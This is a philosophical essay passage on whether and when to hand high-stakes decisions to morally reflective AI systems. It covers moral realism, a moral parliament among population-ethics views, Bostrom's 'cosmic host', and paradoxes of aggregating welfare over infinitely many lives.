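In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AI systems should make most high-stakes decisions once they meet several conditions, including philosophical aptitude and a willingness to change their values for good reasons. To test aptitude, he suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, and designing philosophy benchmarks. These tests would catch a system that reasons badly. For example, examiners could plant an error in a proof like Arrhenius's and see whether the system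 finds it. But philosophers disagree about whether the total view or a critical-level view is correct, so a benchmark that scored the final answer would only measure agreement with its author.

Timing makes this worse. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the handover in that plan should come when AI systems can automate AI research and the continuing work on safety. If that safety work requires conceptual research that is hard to verify, and AI systems are comparatively bad at it, they may be speeding up AI development enormously by the time they are good enough to trust. People would then have the least time to check the systems' work when they most needed to. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* lists three technical ways to make AI systems wiser, and ranks preparing them for difficult, high-stakes philosophy as the most valuable if it succeeds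 but the least tractable.

### If there is a right answer, and if there isn't

Alexander thinks the gap is a problem only for people like him, who believe that morality depends on what we mean by it. He thinks anyone who believes in independent moral facts should do whatever is actually right. *The despair of normative realism bot* sets out one version of that belief, non-naturalist realism, which holds that moral judgments are true only if there are facts beyond everything in our scientific picture of the world, and that such facts exist. On this view, the linear rule is either correct or incorrect, whatever anyone has learned.

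The realist does have something to look for, but Alexander dismisses her problem too quickly. She learned her values from the same cases as everyone else and still has to find out which rule is correct. She can't measure a non-natural fact, so her evidence consists of the same intuitions and arguments that left the question open. Realism does change how she should treat that evidence. If independent thinkers converge on the linear rule, she can take that as a sign that they have discovered a moral fact. Realism also implies that an adviser who picks the wrong rule has made a mistake, possibly a very large one, even if nobody ever notices.

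If there are no such facts, and reflection doesn't decide between two rules, choosing either one isn't an error. The remaining question is who chooses. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that AI systems should then act like a parliament of the views people would hold after ideal reflection. In his example, half the seats go to the total view, 30% to a person-affecting view and 20% to critical-level views. He guesses that this compromise would achieve less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a future not guided by anyone's moral values would achieve less than 10% as much as the compromise.

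The parliament needs a decision procedure as well as a list of members, and the members' moral views don't determine which procedure to use. Suppose it has to choose between running the trillion minds at a welfare of 100 in every galaxy and running the quadrillion at a welfare of 1. The person-affecting members abstain. A majority vote would choose the quadrillion for all 20 billion galaxies, which critical-level members with a level of 2 consider far worse than leaving the galaxies empty. Dividing the galaxies in proportion to seats would give those members 4 billion to use as they think best. The number of seats each view gets is also uncertain, because it depends on which kind of reflection counts as ideal.

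In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have preferences that prevail at the largest scale, such as very advanced civilisations, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Their norms might be part of what makes moral claims true. Or moral truth might be independent of them and they might know it better than we do, since there is no reason to expect our species to be unusually reliable. Either way, human experience would be a small and possibly unrepresentative sample of the evidence. Even the principle of one person, one vote would have competitors, such as one vote per civilisation or per joule of free energy, and Bostrom thinks we shouldn't insist on whichever seems fairest to us.

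We have no way to ask the host, if it exists, what it prefers. Bostrom suggests that we could keep resources in reserve until we can learn its views or have become nearly as wise as it is. He adds that this works only if later generations are willing to act on what they learn, so the first generation still has to pass on that willingness.

### Infinitely many lives

The universe may also contain infinitely many people. Bostrom notes that if it is homogeneous and simply connected, with flat or open geometry, then it is infinite and contains infinitely many civilisations. In that case, principles that no one would question when applied to a village contradict each other.

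Number an endless row of people …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. In world W, everyone from person 1 upwards has an excellent life and everyone else has a neutral one. World W* is the same except that person 0 also has an excellent life. Two principles apply:

- If the same people exist in both worlds, and someone is better off in one of them while nobody is worse off, that world is better.
- If two worlds differ only in who has which life, they are equally good.

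By the first principle, W* is better than W, because person 0 gains and nobody loses. But we can also turn W into W* by giving each person the life of the next person up the row. Person 0 gets person 1's excellent life, person 1 gets person 2's, and so on forever. This adds and removes no lives, so by the second principle the worlds are equally good. The principles therefore can't both be true. With finitely many people they don't conflict, because reshuffling lives can't produce an extra excellent one, so ordinary cases could not have revealed the problem.

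If we weaken the second principle so that only finitely many people can trade places, the contradiction disappears, but the principles give much less guidance. Suppose people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and only the even-numbered people have excellent lives in one world, while only the odd-numbered people do in another. Neither principle now ranks these worlds, even as equal.

Counting in a fixed order gives a ranking, but the ranking depends on the order chosen. If we count 1, 2, 3, 4, …, the world that favours odd numbers is always level or one excellent life ahead. If we count 2, 1, 4, 3, …, the other world is. Counting outwards from the Earth has the same weakness, and it can also conflict with the first principle. Suppose that infinitely many people have welfare +1 and infinitely many have −1, and that travellers heading outwards meet two happy people for every unhappy one. Suppose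 we then rearrange them so that travellers meet two unhappy people for every happy one, and raise each person's welfare by 0.1. Everyone is better off, but the running total, which used to rise by 1 for every three people, now falls by 0.7, so by this count the new world is infinitely worse.

In practice, we may only need to consider the difference we make. *Limits to Value* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues that the reachable universe is finite under current physics. If two plans affect only finitely many people, we can add up the gains and losses for those people and ignore everyone else. A linear view then ranks plans for the 20 billion galaxies just as it would in a finite universe. This approach could fail if choices elsewhere are linked to ours. Bostrom suggests that distant civilisations may base their actions on their models of ours, and if infinitely many of them do, the difference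 we make is no longer finite.

The repair also doesn't work for the bounded rule if the ceiling applies to everyone who exists. With infinitely many good lives elsewhere, total value is already at its limit of a trillion. Filling every reachable galaxy with good lives would then be no better than leaving them empty, and no better than the death of everyone on Earth.
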